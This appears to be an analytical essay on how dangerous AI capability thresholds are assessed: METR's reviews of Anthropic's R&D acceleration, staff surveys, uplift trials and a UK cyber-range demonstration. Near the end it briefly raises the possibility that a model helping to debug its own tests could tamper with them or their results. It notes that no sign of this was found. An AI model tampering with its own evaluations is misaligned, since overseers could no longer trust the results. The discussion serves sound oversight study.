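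METR considers the small sample a lesser problem. If 16 randomly chosen people all say no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still say yes, at 95% confidence. A bigger sample would lower that figure, but it would not make anyone better at the forecast, which concerned tools nobody had built yet and a model the staff had only just begun to use.

Respondents to the same survey estimated that the model raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 answered and only one said 700%, the mean of the others was about 115%. Anthropic had deliberately included staff who were not heavy users, and got lower figures than in earlier surveys of enthusiasts. When a later survey suggested a fourfold gain from the model Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* how the question was worded and how long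 people had spent on it. Outsiders need those details to tell a considered estimate from a guess.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. In February, Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use. METR (2026) published its review on May 8. The review doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had by then.

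Anthropic called its case more tenuous than for any previous model. It still wrote the risk analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. This seems to me the most sensible part of the procedure, because the safeguard then no longer depended on 16 people's answers. That works when the safeguard is a document, but it would be much harder with a safeguard that delayed a company by months.

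### Two years of progress in one

METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced anyone. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Another of Anthropic's thresholds addresses this possibility. The company reaches it when it observes or expects two years of research progress in one year because of AI. No benchmark can measure that pace directly, because it is a property of an organisation's work over a year.

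Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this meant for a researcher's total output and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled it, though others at METR disagreed. A simple formula from economics shows how such an inference can go:

output = codeˢ × other workˢ′, where s + s′ = 1

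If s is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. But if AI writes twice as many lines as a person for the same function, the real increase is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of only 1.6. Kwa assumes a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet they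 fall on opposite sides of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic published a different measure in September. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight, for 26% of the research work measured, up from less than 1% in February. To see what such a share implies for speed, suppose that AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

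overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to speed up much of the remaining work, and Anthropic reported that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

METR's staff examined Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and counts of code, and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

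| Estimate | Factor | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Growth of Anthropic's capability index |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth of the same index |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3–3 plausible) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Kwa | More than 2 | One researcher's output |
| Staff polls, October | About 12 | Staff members' own productivity |

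Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's index figure is higher than the system card's because of the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. Someone with only the public models could reasonably have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed.

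The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Both figures could be true under the speed-up formula. If staff work takes half of a project's time and waiting for experiments to run takes the other half, making the staff 12 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.85. A different split would give a different result, so this agreement doesn't make the polls reliable.

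METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with wide uncertainty. If the threshold counts only the part that AI causes, a doubled pace would fall short of it, because 80% of a 100% increase is an AI-driven factor of 1.8. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If it was 20% below a normal pace, the index has grown at only about 1.5 times the normal pace since October 2025, not 1.9. However, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

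Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

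On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's Ajeya Cotra had already written that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have met the threshold. There is therefore no single date for the crossing. METR considers mid-July plausible, almost four months before Anthropic's declaration. Because the threshold includes expectations, Anthropic could also have declared it met earlier, without any change in its models, by forecasting faster progress.

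Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and any agreement to do so would need a measure of pace. Training compute is the easiest measure to track. But in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", published on December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates had typically been too high. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would next year allow a model that takes about 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train with this year's methods. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting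 it would slow progress somewhat. But a compute limit would be a poor way to tell when models reach a given level of capability.

### A threshold settled by demonstration

A threshold for hacking is easier to test, because a model either gets into a network or doesn't. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date". The range is a simulated company network for testing models, hardened and with no planted way to break in. The institute reported that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

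The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The result therefore does not show how often an attack on a staffed company would succeed, but it does establish a high lower bound on the models' capabilities more firmly than any survey could have. The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

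The change was also fast. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Results on the harder network separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, so models crossed the threshold for this task between two known releases.

Even when a model demonstrates a capability, its developer needs a threshold to compare the result with. In February Anthropic declared its cyber tests saturated, after Opus 4.6 scored nearly 100% on one set with 30 attempts at each problem and 66% on another with a single attempt. But Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk at the time, so the company only decided to build harder tests and watch more closely for misuse. And if GPT-6 Astra had failed on the range, OpenAI would have been in the same position as Anthropic was with its survey.

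### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly choose which participants or tasks get AI help, then compare the results with and without it. The difference in results is called uplift. Because the assignment is random, a large enough trial can separate the effect of the model from the skill of its users.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the best-known software trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They could use AI on about half of the tasks, chosen at random. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is the main reason METR distrusted the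 estimates from Anthropic's staff. Those staff used much better models, so a real gain is likely, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

By the time METR published the result in July 2025, Anthropic had released a new generation of Claude. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) shows that a larger follow-up was already under way. But as models improved and developers came to see them as indispensable, a comparison group became harder to recruit. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks that they wanted to do with it. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial would have understated the gain.

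Anthropic's biology trials for Opus 4.6 had less of this problem, since few people use a chatbot daily for that work. In one trial, participants wrote plans for a creative biology problem. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but expert judges found no plan that was both highly creative and likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 was also not significantly better than Opus 4.5.

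In the other trial, doctoral-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which might stop it from working. Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning, but it lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. The change didn't affect this trial's result, because every group averaged more than 4.5 failures. If a future group averages three, that would count as a warning under the old threshold but not the new one.

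| Model helping the group | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The results in the last two columns follow the time allowed exactly, and Anthropic concedes that the deadlines may explain some of the differences. The columns suggest that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor, but they can't establish it on their own. A fairer comparison would subtract the results of each trial's control group, which had the same deadline.

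The writing itself took only two to four days, but a trial needs far more time than that. Its designers have to write a task and a marking scheme, find qualified people, and mark the results. The number of people is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose scores vary between participants with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 between two groups. They need:

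people per group = 2 × (2.8)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 63

That makes about 126 experts for one comparison, and detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a trial that begins with one model can easily finish after the next has replaced it. Its result is then a lower bound for the newer model, provided the newer model is at least as helpful, but it can't show that the newer model is safe.

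### The argument about lost upper bounds

A METR researcher, giving a personal opinion, argued that in early 2025 developers could still point to tests that their models failed, but a year later the best models had passed most of them. Each replacement test took longer to write and cost more. The researcher estimated that human baselines for fifty new 32-hour tasks would cost over a million dollars. If AI progress continued at the same pace, the researcher expected that by the middle of 2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

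The post considers three substitutes and finds problems with each. Controlled trials take too long. Forecasters outside the companies may know too little, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own employees. Independent assessors with access to company data could do better, but the practice was at an early stage and would still depend on public trust in the assessors. The researcher also questions the aim of finding an upper bound, which people pursue because they assume that the models are still harmless. If capabilities keep growing, even an accurate measurement will at some point stop being reassuring.

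Some readers replied by proposing new kinds of test. One suggested giving several models the same new batch of unsolved problems at once, so that none could have learned the answers from an earlier solution. Others suggested scoring models on achievements in randomly chosen video games, or on running a simulated company under constraints that an AI referee keeps changing. These tests would give strong models room to score higher, but they would help less with setting upper bounds on danger, because nobody knows which game score corresponds to the ability to, for instance, help a novice with a weapon.

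Another reader thought the post had conceded that AI already matched people at everything they do reliably and measurably. Someone replied that this covered only things people can do reliably, measurably and cheaply, since expensive tests remained possible. A third participant objected that proving theorems, like playing chess, is a search through a fairly simple space, so success at it is weak evidence about the rest of human work. The most practical suggestion was to stop writing artificial tests at some point and run pilot studies on real tasks that somebody needs done anyway. This removes much of the cost and suits a threshold such as replacing a junior researcher, but it doesn't work for biological weapons, because nobody can run the real task as a pilot.

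Events since then have partly supported the argument. By November METR had written harder software tasks, so the best public models again had measurable time horizons. This counts against the most pessimistic reading, at least for work that a program can grade. But the independent assessment of Anthropic went much as the researcher had feared, and the public had to take its conclusion largely on trust. The cyber range and Anthropic's November filing also fit the argument, because both produced better evidence that brought no reassurance.

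### Whom the public has to trust

Each kind of evidence asks outsiders to rely on different people.

| Evidence | Who must be trustworthy | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's automated tests | The developer, and any model that helped to run them | Scores, but seldom the private tasks |
| Staff survey | The employees, and whoever words the questions | Wording and counts, if the company publishes them |
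| Controlled trial | The researchers and graders | The design, and the result if someone repeats it |
| Assessment of company data | The assessor, and the company that supplies the data | The conclusion and whatever the company doesn't redact |
| Demonstration on a test network | The institute that built the network | The outcome, if others can use the network and the model |

Even automated tests, which look the most objective, can depend on the model being tested. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle have tampered with either. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and considered the risk small. It also warned that hurried staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

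Surveys and company data are also weak evidence because the company has a stake in the answer. Crossing a threshold brings obligations, which gives the company a reason to report a low figure. But in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that research is going twice as fast. Nobody outside the company can say which incentive was stronger. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also the company's responsible scaling officer. Under the procedure Anthropic described in February, that officer and the chief executive together decide which safeguards a model needs.

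METR is more independent, though not completely. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but that they have given it access to models and free use of them. It also needs the companies' permission to see anything. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the spring review but removed nothing. In the autumn it removed most of the best evidence, but METR kept the right to disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on them, so readers of that assessment at least know where the gaps are.

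Zvi relays a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would let people the company didn't choose read METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. A less drastic check would be to give a second team of assessors the same access. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, so another team might well arrive at a figure other than two.
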